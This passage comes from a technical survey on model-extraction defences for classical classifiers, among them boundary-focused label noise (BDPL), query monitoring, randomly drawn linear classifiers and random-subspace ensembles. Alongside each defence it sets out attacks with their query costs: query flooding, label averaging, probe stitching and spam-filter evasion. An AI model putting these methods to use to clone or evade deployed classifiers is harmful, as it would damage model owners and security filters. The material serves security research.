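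The edges of the zone can also reveal the boundary. In the two-feature example, the zone crosses the line x₂ = 0 between x₁ = −0.5 and x₁ = −0.167. Neighbouring inputs get a mixture of labels inside that interval and the same label outside it. An attacker who finds both edges can take the midpoint, −0.333, which is exactly where the boundary crosses the line. This would work even if the layer tossed a fair coin throughout the zone. If the boundary is curved, the midpoint is only an approximation.

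Suppose, though, that the attacker learns nothing at all inside the zone, and that a share s of honest inputs falls there. A clone that is right everywhere else and guesses inside the zone disagrees with the undefended model on s/2 of those inputs. Customers meanwhile get a flipped label on a share ρs, which is 0.465s at ε = 0.01. The owner gives up nearly as much as the attacker loses. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) derives a 45-degree line between the server's utility and the attacker's for one pair of attack and defence, and treats BDPL as an instance of that defence. (It puts the flip probability at ε = 0.01 at 0.48, which does not match Zheng and colleagues' formula.)

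Flipped labels near the boundary may do less harm than this count suggests, since a model is often unsure there. If the undefended model is right on only 60% of the inputs in the zone, flipping labels with probability 0.465 lowers its accuracy there to 51%, a loss of nine points. Where the model is nearly always right, customers lose almost half of their correct answers to the same noise.

### BDPL against line search and image queries

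Zheng and colleagues tested BDPL on two public data sets, one on whether mushrooms are poisonous and one on whether adults earn more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. Their attacker searched along lines between inputs with different labels, then trained a clone of the same type as the target. With features scaled from −1 to 1, Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, the clone's fidelity on sensitive inputs was up to 12 percentage points lower than with no defence. The width of the zone mattered more than the amount of noise in it. Lowering ε from 0.64 to 0.01, which raises ρ from 0.22 to 0.465, reduced fidelity by at most four points.

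*Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, an extended version of the work by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, adds classifiers with more than two classes and measures the loss to honest users on test data. More than 80% of the answers stayed unchanged in seven of the eight combinations of data and model, and close to 90% in four of them. If flipping with probability 0.465 changes 20% of the answers, 43% of the honest inputs must lie in the zone near the boundary, and if it changes 10%, the share is 22%. For the exception, the logistic regression on income, the share was higher than 43%. With a zone this wide, the claim that most honest inputs lie far from the boundary is overstated.

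Both papers compare BDPL with uniform flipping, using logistic regression on the mushroom data. Zheng and colleagues tuned the uniform noise until the clones' overall fidelity was the same under both defences. The clone's fidelity on sensitive inputs was then five to seven points lower under BDPL, which shows that BDPL moves the clone's errors towards the boundary. They don't report how many of the model's answers the uniform noise changed. To show that BDPL protects the model with less loss to customers, they would have had to compare the defences at equal loss, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

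In most tests the clones stopped improving before 5,000 queries. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence of an upper bound that more queries cannot overcome, but their attacker ran the original line-search code, which does not correct for wrong labels. The plateau is a limit of that attack, and an attacker who averaged over neighbouring inputs might well get past it.

The extended paper also describes a version in which the noise fades gradually with distance from the boundary. It replaces ε in the formula with ε multiplied by the input's distance from the boundary and divided by Δ. At ε = 0.16, the flip probability is 0.5 on the boundary, 0.36 at distance Δ and 0.12 at eight times Δ. This version reduced the fidelity of logistic-regression clones by up to four points more than ordinary BDPL did, with more than 80% of honest answers unchanged. It has the same weakness as the gradual watermark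 band, because the share of flipped labels in a small neighbourhood now depends on how far that neighbourhood is from the boundary.

BDPL reduced fidelity less in attacks that used natural images. Zheng and colleagues tested it against ActiveThief, a published attack that queries an image classifier with unrelated photographs, on networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. When the attacker picked photographs at random, BDPL lowered fidelity by 1.5 points on both networks. When the attacker favoured images near the boundary, it lowered fidelity by 4 points for the digits and 2.7 for CIFAR-10. The defence also made up to one in ten answers to honest users wrong. Zheng and colleagues think the effect on random photographs was small because few of them fall in the zone near the boundary, and they warn that the probing test may behave unexpectedly with thousands of features.

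### Query flooding

*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known attack on BDPL, which combines equation solving with repeated queries. For a linear model, the attacker prepares the inputs that equation solving needs and sends each one twice. They use the spread of the answers to judge what kind of noise the server adds and to compute a 95% confidence interval for each true output. If an interval is too wide, they double the number of repeats. Once all the intervals are narrow enough, they average the answers and solve the equations for the weights. For non-linear models, the attacker trains a clone on the averaged answers instead.

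Yan and colleagues tested query flooding on logistic regressions and neural networks for four data sets with 5 to 112 features. With BDPL in place, the clones still matched their targets on more than 80% of test inputs in every case, close to the rate without any defence. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore write in their survey that query flooding broke BDPL.

The experiment doesn't fully support that verdict. Yan and colleagues set ε to 1, where the flip probability is 0.16, whereas Zheng and colleagues had mostly used 0.01. The number of repeats grows with 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 200 at ε = 0.01, so flooding at the original setting would take about 90 times as many queries. Yan and colleagues also don't mention that BDPL stores its answers, which makes exact repeats useless. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, makes the more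 careful claim that BDPL fails against a later extraction attack if it has no cache. Averaging BDPL's answers also yields a label, not the numerical output that the equations require. A fidelity above 80% is no great advance either, since Yan and colleagues note that clones in the original BDPL tests came close to 90% with many queries.

The underlying criticism still holds despite these objections. BDPL adds the same amount of noise to the millionth sensitive query as to the first, so the attacker keeps accumulating evidence, even if the cache forces them to use neighbouring inputs.

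To fix this, Yan and colleagues propose increasing the noise as the attacker learns more. A monitor compares each query and its answer with the training data and earlier queries to estimate how much new information about the training data the user has obtained. The server lowers ε as the user's total approaches a limit. On an example curve in the paper, ε starts at 1, falls to 0.32 at nine tenths of the limit, and reaches zero at the limit. If BDPL supplies the noise, these values of ε give flip probabilities of 0.16, 0.30 and 0.5.

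Under query flooding, the method kept the clones' accuracy between 50% and 60%, where guessing between two classes gives 50%. After 20,000 queries, the defended service's own accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on its settings. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the method slows the attack without eliminating it, and they leave attackers who share queries among several accounts to future work. That gap is serious because an attacker can open new accounts if the server keeps a separate total for each one, and ordinary customers use up the limit if it keeps one total for everybody. Zheng and colleagues had raised the same objection to monitoring when they argued for noise.

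### Moving the input and voting over its neighbours

A server can concentrate wrong answers near the boundary without measuring how far each input is from it. *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing* (Grana, 2020) proposes adding noise to the input before passing it to the model. The label changes only if the noise moves the input across the boundary. If the model is linear and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every direction, the label changes for half of the inputs on the boundary, 16% of those at distance σ and 2.3% of those at distance 2σ.

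If the server draws fresh noise for each query, these percentages help an attacker who wants to copy a linear model. An attacker who sends one input a thousand times and sees the rarer label 16% of the time knows that the input lies about one σ from the boundary. An undefended service that returns only labels would not have revealed that distance. Repeating this for d + 1 suitable inputs gives the attacker roughly the same equations as they would get if the service returned scores.

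Grana claims that, for non-linear models, input noise can hide the true parameters while changing the output negligibly. That may hinder an attacker who wants the parameters, but it offers little protection against one who wants the predictions. If the defended model gives nearly the same answers as the undefended one, an attacker who clones it accurately also gets a close copy of the undefended model.

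Region-based classification, which Cao and Gong designed against evasion, runs the model on many random points around the input and returns the most frequent label. The vote removes most of the randomness that a single noisy input would produce. At a distance of 0.1σ from a straight boundary, one noisy copy gets the wrong label 46% of the time, but a vote over 1,000 copies is wrong only about 0.6% of the time. The vote therefore leaves a straight boundary in place, with a very thin band around it where the answers are uncertain. On a curved boundary, the vote also changes some answers systematically, because an input in a narrow spike of one class gets the label of the class around it. This smooths the boundary, which may even make the model easier to copy.

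### Tests on label-only attacks against image classifiers

In the same 2025 study, Oliynyk and colleagues tested both of these defences against attackers who see only labels. The targets were three CIFAR-10 classifiers with accuracies between 91.76% and 97.14%. The attacks used 1,000 to 45,000 queries, drawn from the original training images, similar photographs or artificial images generated by a diffusion model. The attackers selected queries at random, by active learning, by altering images to lie near the clone's boundary, or by combining the last two methods. Oliynyk and colleagues set the defences to change about 1% of the target's labels, because they considered only a small loss of correctness acceptable. In most cases, the clone's performance fell by no more than 1%.

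The effect was likely to be small at that setting. If 1% of 45,000 labels are wrong, the attacker still has about 44,550 correct ones, and networks usually tolerate a few mislabelled examples. Oliynyk and colleagues tested only one ten-class classification task and give one overall result for the two defences. They did not test BDPL, or noise heavy enough to visibly degrade the service. The closest evidence on stronger noise is the ActiveThief experiment, in which BDPL changed up to 10% of honest answers and the clones lost between 1.5 and 4 points.

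## Drawing a different classifier for each query

Adding noise to inputs makes wrong answers most likely near the decision boundary. A server can get a similar effect by varying the model instead. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014), in *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*, proposed learning a distribution of linear classifiers and drawing a new one for every query. The classifiers are all accurate, so they agree about most ordinary inputs. But their boundaries differ slightly, so an attacker who uses bisection to find the boundary is searching for one that moves after every answer. A year later, the same three researchers published the query-synthesis algorithm that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used to copy the digits classifier in 900 queries.

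### A distribution of accurate classifiers

The training method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues produces a mean weight vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, whereas ordinary training produces a single weight vector. Σ describes how much each weight varies around its mean and how the weights vary together. For each query x, the server draws a new weight vector w from the normal distribution N(μ, Σ) and returns the sign of ⟨w, x⟩.

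The score ⟨w, x⟩ is a sum of normally distributed weights multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is normally distributed too, with mean ⟨μ, x⟩ and variance xᵀΣx. The drawn classifier disagrees with the mean classifier when its score has the opposite sign to ⟨μ, x⟩. For that to happen, the score has to deviate from its mean by more than |⟨μ, x⟩|. The flip probability, measured against the mean classifier, is therefore

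ρ(x) = Φ(−|⟨μ, x⟩| / √(xᵀΣx)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The fraction is the distance of the mean score from zero in standard deviations.

Suppose the mean classifier is the two-feature model 1.5x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, and each of its three parameters varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The input (0, 0) has a mean score of 0.5, five standard deviations from zero, so the server flips fewer than one answer in a million. At (−0.3, 0), the mean score is 0.05, about 0.48 standard deviations from zero, and the server flips 32% of the answers.

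Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the training as a convex optimisation problem, which means that it has no false optima in which a solver could get stuck, and existing software solves it efficiently. The formula for ρ(x) helps to explain how a demand for accuracy can fit into such a problem. Suppose the owner wants at least 97.7% of the drawn classifiers to be right about a training input x whose correct label y is +1 or −1. This is the same as requiring

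y⟨μ, x⟩ ≥ 2√(xᵀΣx).

If the solver works with a matrix A for which Σ = AAᵀ, the square root √(xᵀΣx) is the length of Aᵀx, and the allowed pairs of μ and A form a convex set. The problem must also favour variety among the classifiers, because otherwise the solver could set Σ to zero and return a single classifier. A larger separation parameter C makes the classifiers more alike.

Random weights have an advantage over random inputs when the boundary passes through the origin. An attacker can then overcome input noise by sending 1,000x instead of x, since the label stays the same and the noise becomes negligible relative to the query. With random weights, rescaling x multiplies the mean score and its standard deviation by the same factor, so the probability of a flipped label doesn't change.

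### Why searches near the boundary stall

An attacker can still send each input many times and take the majority answer. The voting bound for fixed flip probabilities shows how quickly this becomes expensive. The figures below again assume an attack with 900 different inputs and a 95% chance that every vote is right, at $0.0001 a query:

| Distance of the mean score from zero, in standard deviations | Flip probability | Repeats per input | Price for 900 inputs |
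|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 87 | $8 |
| 0.1 | 0.460 | 12,354 | $1,112 |
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 1.23 million | $111,000 |

Close to the boundary, the number of repeats needed grows with the inverse square of the distance. Each bisection step roughly halves the distance, so it needs about four times as many repeats as the last, and ten more steps multiply the number by about a million. Without noise, ten more steps take ten queries. The general guarantee for voting doesn't apply here, because the flip probability gets arbitrarily close to one half.

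Dimension coupling has the same difficulty, even though it doesn't rely on repeats. Suppose the attacker runs it with ρ = 0.4 and the true flip probability at the chosen inputs is 0.496. The attacker then multiplies the probability of the true direction by 1.2 after 50.4% of the answers and by 0.8 after the other 49.6%. In a typical run of a hundred answers, the probability of the true direction falls to about 15% of its starting value, so the attacker ends up favouring a wrong direction.

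Chandrasekaran and colleagues checked how often this defence flips the answers to such queries. They classified each input that dimension coupling generates with 1,000 drawn classifiers and found that, on average, close to half disagreed with the undefended model for the various settings of C. Most of the inputs lay very close to the boundary, as did those of the 900-query algorithm. This also suggests why making the classifiers more alike doesn't make the attack work, since the attacker only gets closer to the boundary before the answers become too noisy to use.

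Some of their averages were slightly above one half. They conclude that neither voting nor standard dimension coupling will extract the model, since an attacker can't know in advance where this happens. But the flip probability can never exceed one half when measured against the mean classifier. Higher values must come from sampling error in the 1,000 draws, or from inputs between the boundaries of the undefended model and the mean classifier. Voting eventually settles on the mean classifier's label for every input, including these, but close to its boundary this takes far too many queries.

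### The original comparison

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their defence against two active-learning algorithms, which assumed that inputs follow a normal distribution. The algorithms learned from three versions of the service. The first drew a new classifier for each query, the second used a fixed classifier, and the third used a fixed classifier but added a random number between −1 and 1 to the score before taking its sign. On 15 public data sets from the UC Irvine repository, the attacker's geometric error was typically about ten times larger when the classifier changed with each query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who summarise these results, also report that the defence caused no notable loss in predictive accuracy.

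The comparison with added noise suggests that unreliable answers do not fully explain the result. But the tenfold error shows only how these two algorithms performed, and an attacker who knows that the server draws its classifiers from a distribution has no reason to keep using an algorithm that searches for one fixed boundary.

### Averaging the answers to random queries

The attack that Chandrasekaran and colleagues devised doesn't search for the boundary at all. It has four steps:

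1. Draw m inputs uniformly at random from the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length one.
2. Send each input once and record the label y, which is +1 or −1.
3. Multiply each input by its label and average the results to get a vector v.
4. Divide v by its length and return it as the clone's weight vector.

The average points towards the mean classifier μ because inputs that mirror each other across μ have the same expected answer. Let μ = (1, 0), let both weights vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.6, and consider the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Both have a mean score of 0.6, which is one standard deviation from zero, so the server answers +1 with probability 0.841 and −1 with probability 0.159. The expected value of y is therefore 0.683 for both. Multiplying each input by this value gives (0.41, 0.55) and (0.41, −0.55). When the attacker adds these, the second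 components cancel and the sum points along μ.

Every input on the sphere has such mirror images, which have the same mean score but opposite components perpendicular to μ, so those components average out to zero. The contributions along μ are positive on average, because a label is more likely than not to agree with the mean classifier. The noise therefore makes v shorter but doesn't turn it away from μ.

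Random inputs also get more reliable answers than carefully chosen ones. If each weight has a standard deviation of 1/√d and μ has length one, the server flips about a quarter of the answers to random inputs. An attacker learns a little from each of these answers, but one who searches close to the boundary soon gets labels that are almost random.

The proof covers the case in which all weights vary independently with the same standard deviation σ. The attacker supplies an upper limit σ̂ on this value, which must be at least 1/√d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's geometric error is then at most ε if the number of queries is

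m = (15π)²/ε² · d · max(1, dσ̂²) · ln(2d/δ).

The attacker can use the length of v to check the limit. If σ̂ is correct, v is almost certainly at least 1/(12dσ̂) long. If the true σ is at least twenty times larger than σ̂, v is almost certainly shorter than that, and the algorithm reports failure. The paper advises the attacker to reduce σ̂ and try again, but its own proof implies that σ̂ was too small and that the attacker should raise it.

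If the weights vary by different amounts, the symmetry is no longer exact. With two features and heavy noise, if one weight's standard deviation is twice the other's, the average can miss μ by about 0.16 however many queries the attacker sends. With more features, xᵀΣx varies less across random inputs, so the bias should shrink unless a few directions dominate the variance. The attacker could also estimate Σ together with μ. For any Σ, the two answers are equally likely exactly where ⟨μ, x⟩ = 0, so the mean classifier's boundary remains identifiable.

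Storing old answers offers no protection, because the attacker never sends the same input twice. If the owner saved effort by keeping one drawn classifier for a day or a customer session, the attacker could copy that fixed classifier with a few hundred queries.

### What precision costs

For 64 features, σ̂ = 1/8, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 112 million queries. Far fewer are enough in practice, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest dividing the constant (15π)², about 2,200, by 100 or 1,000. Their experiments needed at most about 10⁴ queries for a geometric error of 0.1 and about 10⁷ for an error of 0.001. At $0.0001 a query, a clone with an error of 0.1 costs at most about $1, and one with an error of 0.001 about $1,000.

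A rough calculation shows where the slack in the bound comes from. After m queries, the components perpendicular to μ have not cancelled completely and leave a remainder about 1/√m long. The component along μ is about 0.8/√(d(1 + dσ²)) long. The error is roughly the ratio of the two, so the attacker needs about

m ≈ 1.57 · d(1 + dσ²)/ε²

queries, or some 20,000 in the 64-feature example. If σ is very small, the estimate for an error of 0.1 ranges from 1,600 queries with 10 features to 10,000 with 64, which agrees with the experiments. For an error of 0.001 it gives 16 to 100 million, somewhat more than the reported 10⁷.

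Without a defence, the query-synthesis algorithm reached an error of 0.001 on four data sets in 135 to 700 queries, for seven cents or less. Drawing a new classifier for each query thus made this error at least 14,000 times as expensive to reach. Flipping 40% of all answers at random protects the model much less, since dimension coupling can then reach an error of 10⁻⁴ on the digits for only $3.65. The averaging attack would cost about $100,000 for the same error, assuming the number of queries keeps growing with 1/ε².

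A cleverer attacker may need fewer queries than averaging does. Fisher information, a measure of how precisely random observations can determine an unknown quantity, gives an approximate minimum of 1.57(d − 1)²σ²/ε² queries when all weights vary equally and the clone is already close. This is nearly as many as averaging needs if dσ² is well above one, but it can be far fewer if the classifiers are very similar. With 64 features, σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the minimum is about 620,000 queries, or $62, while averaging needs about 100 million. An attacker could try to approach the minimum by roughly locating the boundary, sending many different inputs near it, and then finding the weight vector that best fits all the answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not test such an attack.

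Even this minimum grows with 1/ε², so each further decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many queries. Against a fixed classifier, or one that flips its answers with a fixed probability, each one adds only a roughly constant number of queries. The defence therefore changes how query complexity grows, which flipping answers with a fixed probability cannot do.

Whether this matters depends on how closely the attacker needs to copy the classifier. The one-dollar clone has a geometric error of 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about six degrees between its weight vector and that of the mean classifier. The two therefore agree on about 97% of inputs spread evenly in all directions. Agreement on customers' inputs could be higher or lower, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that geometric error often has no direct relation to the error on real data.

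### Does a copy of the mean classifier count as theft?

A server that draws a new classifier for each query doesn't quite fit the extraction game, which assumes that the server holds one secret model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat μ as the secret and measure the attacker's error against it. The owner could object that the server almost certainly never used the copied model to answer a query.

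The objection matters little to a thief who wants predictions. On every input, the mean classifier gives the service's most frequent answer, so no clone with fixed answers could agree with the service more often. It even agrees with the service more often than two of the service's answers to the same query agree with each other. If the flip probability at some input is 0.3, the mean classifier disagrees with 30% of the service's answers, but a customer who sends the same query twice gets two different answers 42% of the time.

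Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, give a general limit on how much such randomness can protect. Their server chooses among several classifiers, using classifier j with probability pⱼ. The attacker could copy just one of them, classifier i. The clone would match the server's answers whenever the server used i. When the server used another classifier j, the clone would disagree on the share Δᵢⱼ of inputs on which i and j differ. Its total disagreement with the service is the sum of pⱼΔᵢⱼ over the other classifiers, and the attacker can choose the i that makes this sum smallest.

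When there are only two possible answers, two classifiers can differ on an input only if one of them is wrong about it. If no classifier is wrong on more than 5% of inputs, any two differ on at most 10%, so an attacker with enough data can always build a clone that disagrees with the service on at most 10%. The same reasoning applies to classifiers drawn from a normal distribution, provided every draw meets the accuracy requirement. The owner can raise this limit by including less accurate classifiers, but Vorobeychik and Li point out that this also makes the service's answers less accurate.

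A thief planning evasion can also use the mean classifier. If a spammer rewrites a message until it lies two standard deviations inside the harmless side of the mean boundary, about 98% of the drawn classifiers will let it through. The spammer has to change the message a little more than against a fixed filter, and needs to know the approximate size of Σ to judge how much more.

The attacker doesn't learn the spread of the classifiers, which would be needed to imitate the service's random behaviour. A buyer of the stolen model is unlikely to want that behaviour, but the attacker could estimate the spread by repeating a few well-chosen inputs, because the share of minority answers gives the ratio between an input's mean score and its standard deviation.

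### Why its critics still favoured this approach

Chandrasekaran and colleagues broke this defence but still called input-dependent randomisation "the most promising direction" for designing effective defences, and gave this method as their example. Fixed flipping had failed, and they reasoned that only a defence that treats inputs differently can make some answers completely uninformative and still serve its customers. Both of the efficient query-synthesis algorithms they tried failed against random draws, and the attack that worked was far less efficient.

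Another of their results supports the idea that a server could treat attackers and customers differently. They used Hotelling's T² test, which checks whether two sets of multidimensional data have the same mean, to compare queries from both algorithms with the training data on three data sets. The differences were far too large to be due to chance. They considered rejecting outliers but noted that some customers have legitimate reasons to send them. Adding noise near the boundary would affect these customers less, since an unusual input far from the boundary still gets the right answer.

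It is less clear that the approach can prevent extraction rather than just make it harder. The averaging attack works because the noise is symmetric around μ, so an owner could try to make it asymmetric. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that simple averaging works when the flip probability is constant, but not when it can vary freely below a limit. But asymmetric noise would have to affect the random inputs that the attacker sends, and most of these need not be near the boundary. An attacker could also still learn passively from realistic inputs.

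### Random choice among neural networks

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) tested two forms of the same idea on neural networks in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*. In one, the owner trains a pool of networks on the same data from different random starting points, and the server picks one at random for each query. In the other, the owner trains a single network, and the server adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the network's weights. The second version takes much less computation because it requires only one round of training, and the server can draw new noise for every query with almost no extra computation.

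Their experiments measured protection against evasion. The attacker knew everything about one network, including its weights, and used this to alter images so that they would fool another network from the pool or a noisy version of the original. Such attacks often succeed, a property called transferability, because networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. With M networks in the pool, the chance that the server uses the one the attacker knows is 1/M.

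Zhou and colleagues tested image classifiers for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and German traffic signs. For each experiment they altered 1,000 test images with evasion attacks designed by Carlini and Wagner, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. They report that weight noise alone made a network up to 74.2% more resilient. They also tested groups of 10, 20 and 50 random models that answered together. As in other evasion tests of this kind, the attacker has a working model from the start, so the results don't measure resistance to extraction.

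Their conditions for success even suggest that extraction would be fairly easy. The noise must not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, so a thief who sends ordinary photographs will get almost the same labels as from a fixed network and can train a clone on them. With a pool of networks, the labels vary wherever the networks disagree. Suppose the pool has ten equally likely networks and any two disagree on 8% of photographs. By Vorobeychik and Li's argument, a perfect copy of any one network would disagree with the service on 7.2% of photographs. A clone trained on answers from all ten could do better by learning the most common label for each kind of image.

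The disagreement between the networks therefore determines how much a pool can protect, and Zhou and colleagues also require the decision boundaries to be far apart. They estimate this distance from the spread of the weights, which is unreliable because reordering the neurons within a layer, together with their connections, can change nearly every weight in the list without changing any answer. Counting the inputs on which two networks disagree would be more informative.

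Random weights should do more against attacks that recover a network's exact parameters from labels, because points on the boundary are hard to find when it moves with every query. Attackers can't use the averaging attack instead, because it relies on the symmetry of a linear classifier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left the analysis of deep networks to future work, because working out how each answer narrows down the possible networks is very complicated.

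Most later work on random classifiers has also concentrated on evasion. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Randomizing SVM Against Adversarial Attacks Under Uncertainty*, again learned a distribution of linear classifiers, but to withstand manipulated inputs. *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* describes networks whose random weights are constrained during training, and reports that they improved accuracy on altered images by 25.87% over a ResNet18 baseline.

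Even against evasion, the defence can lose much of its effect when the attacker plans for the randomness. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) studies attackers who know the set of classifiers but not which one the server will use. An alteration that fools one classifier may fail against the others, so the attacker also chooses at random among several alterations. Finding the best such strategy is NP-hard in general if the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, even when all the classifiers are linear. The paper's method was still highly effective against both linear models and deep networks.

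## Classifiers trained on random feature subsets

Choosing a classifier at random protects a model only on inputs where the classifiers disagree, and networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. The random subspace method makes the classifiers differ by training each member of the ensemble on its own random subset of the features. One member of a spam filter may then classify an email by its wording and another by its links, and neither is affected by changes in features it doesn't use.

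The service can let all members vote, so that the same input always gets the same answer, or pick one member at random for each query. The two designs hide different things from an attacker.

### What voting and random selection hide

Suppose a spam filter checks four yes-or-no warning signs and has three members. Member A uses signs 1 and 2, member B uses signs 1 and 3, and member C uses signs 3 and 4. Each member answers "spam" if both of its signs are present. The attacker starts with an email that has all four signs and removes some of them:

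| Signs removed | A | B | C | Vote | "Spam" answers from a random member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | spam | spam | spam | spam | 100% |
| 1 | harmless | harmless | spam | harmless | 33% |
| 2 | harmless | spam | spam | spam | 67% |
| 3 | spam | harmless | harmless | harmless | 33% |
| 4 | spam | spam | harmless | spam | 67% |
| 2 and 4 | harmless | spam | harmless | harmless | 33% |

If the members vote, an attacker who tests single changes to this email will miss signs 2 and 4, because removing either one changes only one member's answer and the other two outvote it. But the answers are repeatable, so the attacker can leave out sign 2, test the others again, and find that removing sign 4 now flips the label.

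If the service picks a member at random for each query, removing any sign lowers the share of "spam" answers, but a single answer does not reliably show this. An attacker who removes sign 2 and sends the email twelve times has a more than 99% chance of seeing "harmless" at least once. Repeated queries also let the attacker estimate the vote count, which the voting service never shows.

An attacker can turn random selection back into voting by repeating each query and taking the most frequent answer, which is also the result of the vote. With an odd number M of equally likely members, the closest possible vote has a margin of one. The flip probability relative to the vote is therefore at most (M − 1)/(2M), and the number of repeats needed grows no faster than M². For three members, the bound of Chandrasekaran and colleagues gives about 700 repeats per input, so an attack with 900 different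 inputs would cost $63 in all. Unlike a continuous distribution of classifiers, a finite pool can't push the flip probability arbitrarily close to one half.

An ensemble of linear classifiers offers little protection if the service adds up the members' scores or picks one member per query. Adding up the scores, instead of counting votes, makes the ensemble itself a linear classifier, so the 900-query attack works unchanged. If the service picks one member per query, the averaging attack recovers the mean of the members' weight vectors, each scaled to length one.

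### Early tests on spam filters

Researchers first studied these ensembles mainly as a defence against evasion. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) summarises 2010 work by Biggio, Fumera and Roli that compared the random subspace method with bagging, which trains each member on a random sample of the examples. Both made evasion harder. Random feature subsets worked better when a few features carried most of the information, and bagging worked better when the weights were already evenly spread.

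Combining the members in effect averages their weights. A member trained without the most telling feature has to rely on weaker ones, so a spammer can no longer get through by removing one suspicious word. However, spreading weight across more features doesn't make a linear model harder to copy. If the service shows scores, d + 1 queries are enough to copy a model with d features, whatever its weights are.

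Sethi and colleagues also describe a 2008 experiment in which Biggio and colleagues randomised how a spam filter combined its members' answers. They prepared 100 sets of weights for the members, and the filter used one set at random each time. This, too, made simulated evasion harder.

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, tested a spam filter that switched at random between two classifiers. They used 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails and compressed the frequencies of about 250,000 words into 20 features. Each of the two classifiers used ten randomly drawn features, and they compared the filter with a single classifier that used all 20.

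| Filter | Accuracy on unaltered emails | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Two classifiers, 10 features each | 96.2% | 86.8% |

Colbaugh and colleagues proposed the random switching to make reverse engineering harder, but this experiment measured evasion. The attack added a vector to the emails' features, chosen to cause many errors without changing the features too much. They computed a separate vector for each filter directly from the classifiers, so the attacker sent no queries and already had everything that extraction could provide. The result suggests that the pair is harder to evade even for an attacker who knows both members.

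### Stitching the feature subsets together

Sethi and colleagues tested voting and random selection against an attacker who sees only whether the service accepts or rejects an input. Their voting ensemble had 50 linear classifiers, each trained on a random half of the features. They used five data sets: artificial data, recordings of mouse movements by humans and bots, phishing pages, and two pairs of handwritten digits. They repeated every experiment 30 times.

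The basic attack sends varied probes, keeps those the service accepts, and generates more inputs from them. Between 92.8% and 99.6% of the resulting inputs passed the voting ensemble. On average, this pass rate differed by only about one percentage point from that of a single linear classifier.

Voting did so little because the attacker could use any accepted input. A spammer who has to get one particular message through must change enough of its features to make most members of the ensemble accept it. An attacker with no particular starting point can try different combinations of features. Sethi and colleagues analyse a simplified case with yes-or-no features, where a "yes" on any feature indicates the same class. In that case, a random probe passes a majority vote about half the time, as often as it passes a model with a single feature.

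But many accepted inputs imitated legitimate data in only some features. Sethi and colleagues measured this with a separate ensemble trained on the original data, counting an accepted attack input as uncertain if the winning side got at most 75% of the votes. An owner can notice such inputs because an ensemble's members disagree about them unusually often.

A more careful attacker can remove them by combining models trained on separate groups of features. Suppose the service accepts an input if either x₁ or x₂ is above 0.5. The attacker trains one model on x₁ and another on x₂, using the service's answers as labels, and keeps only the probes that both models accept. These probes have both features above 0.5, although the service requires only one.

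For the real attack, the attacker trained 50 linear classifiers on the probes, again using half the features for each, and kept a probe only if at least 90% of the classifiers agreed about it. The attack then generated new inputs from the remaining accepted probes. It needed no information about the service beyond its answers.

| Data set | Uncertain inputs, basic attack | Uncertain inputs, stitching attack |
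|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 28% | 1% |
| Mouse movements | 19% | 0.2% |
| Phishing pages | 62% | 19% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 73% | 22% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 66% | 16% |

With stitching, 99.9% of the attack inputs passed on every data set. The attacker's 50 classifiers are a kind of clone, and the fall in uncertain inputs suggests they captured the influence of many features. Sethi and colleagues didn't measure how often the clone agreed with the service, so this is only indirect evidence about fidelity.

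They then randomised the answers. If 40 of the 50 members accepted an input, the service accepted it with probability 0.8, which has the same effect as picking one member at random. Randomising the answers reduced the basic attack's success rate by 22.9% on average, because some of the probes that the attacker kept had passed by chance.

To correct for this, the attacker sent each probe five times and kept it only if the service accepted it every time. The success rate rose again by 16.7%, and the remaining difference from the voting ensemble was 5.1% on average. A probe that half the members accept passes this test 3% of the time, while one that 95% of them accept passes 77% of the time. Repeating the probes therefore selects those on which the members agree. Against the voting service, the attacker had to train an ensemble to find such probes.

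Sethi and colleagues conclude that the owner should leave some informative features out of the deployed model. They removed a random half of the features and repeated the stitching attack. About 99% of the attack inputs still passed, but an ensemble that used all the features now gave uncertain predictions for between 7.5% and 65% of them. Accuracy fell by up to 4.6 percentage points. An attacker cannot learn the importance of a feature that the deployed model ignores, however many queries they send. Leaving features out therefore protects what the owner knows about the data, but a model with fewer features should be easier to copy.

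### Malware detectors that switch features

In *RHMD*, Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues (2017) directly measured extraction of hardware malware detectors, which classify a running program by low-level measurements of processor activity. Each detector used one of three feature sets: how often the program executes various instructions, the distances between successive memory accesses, or events such as taken branches.

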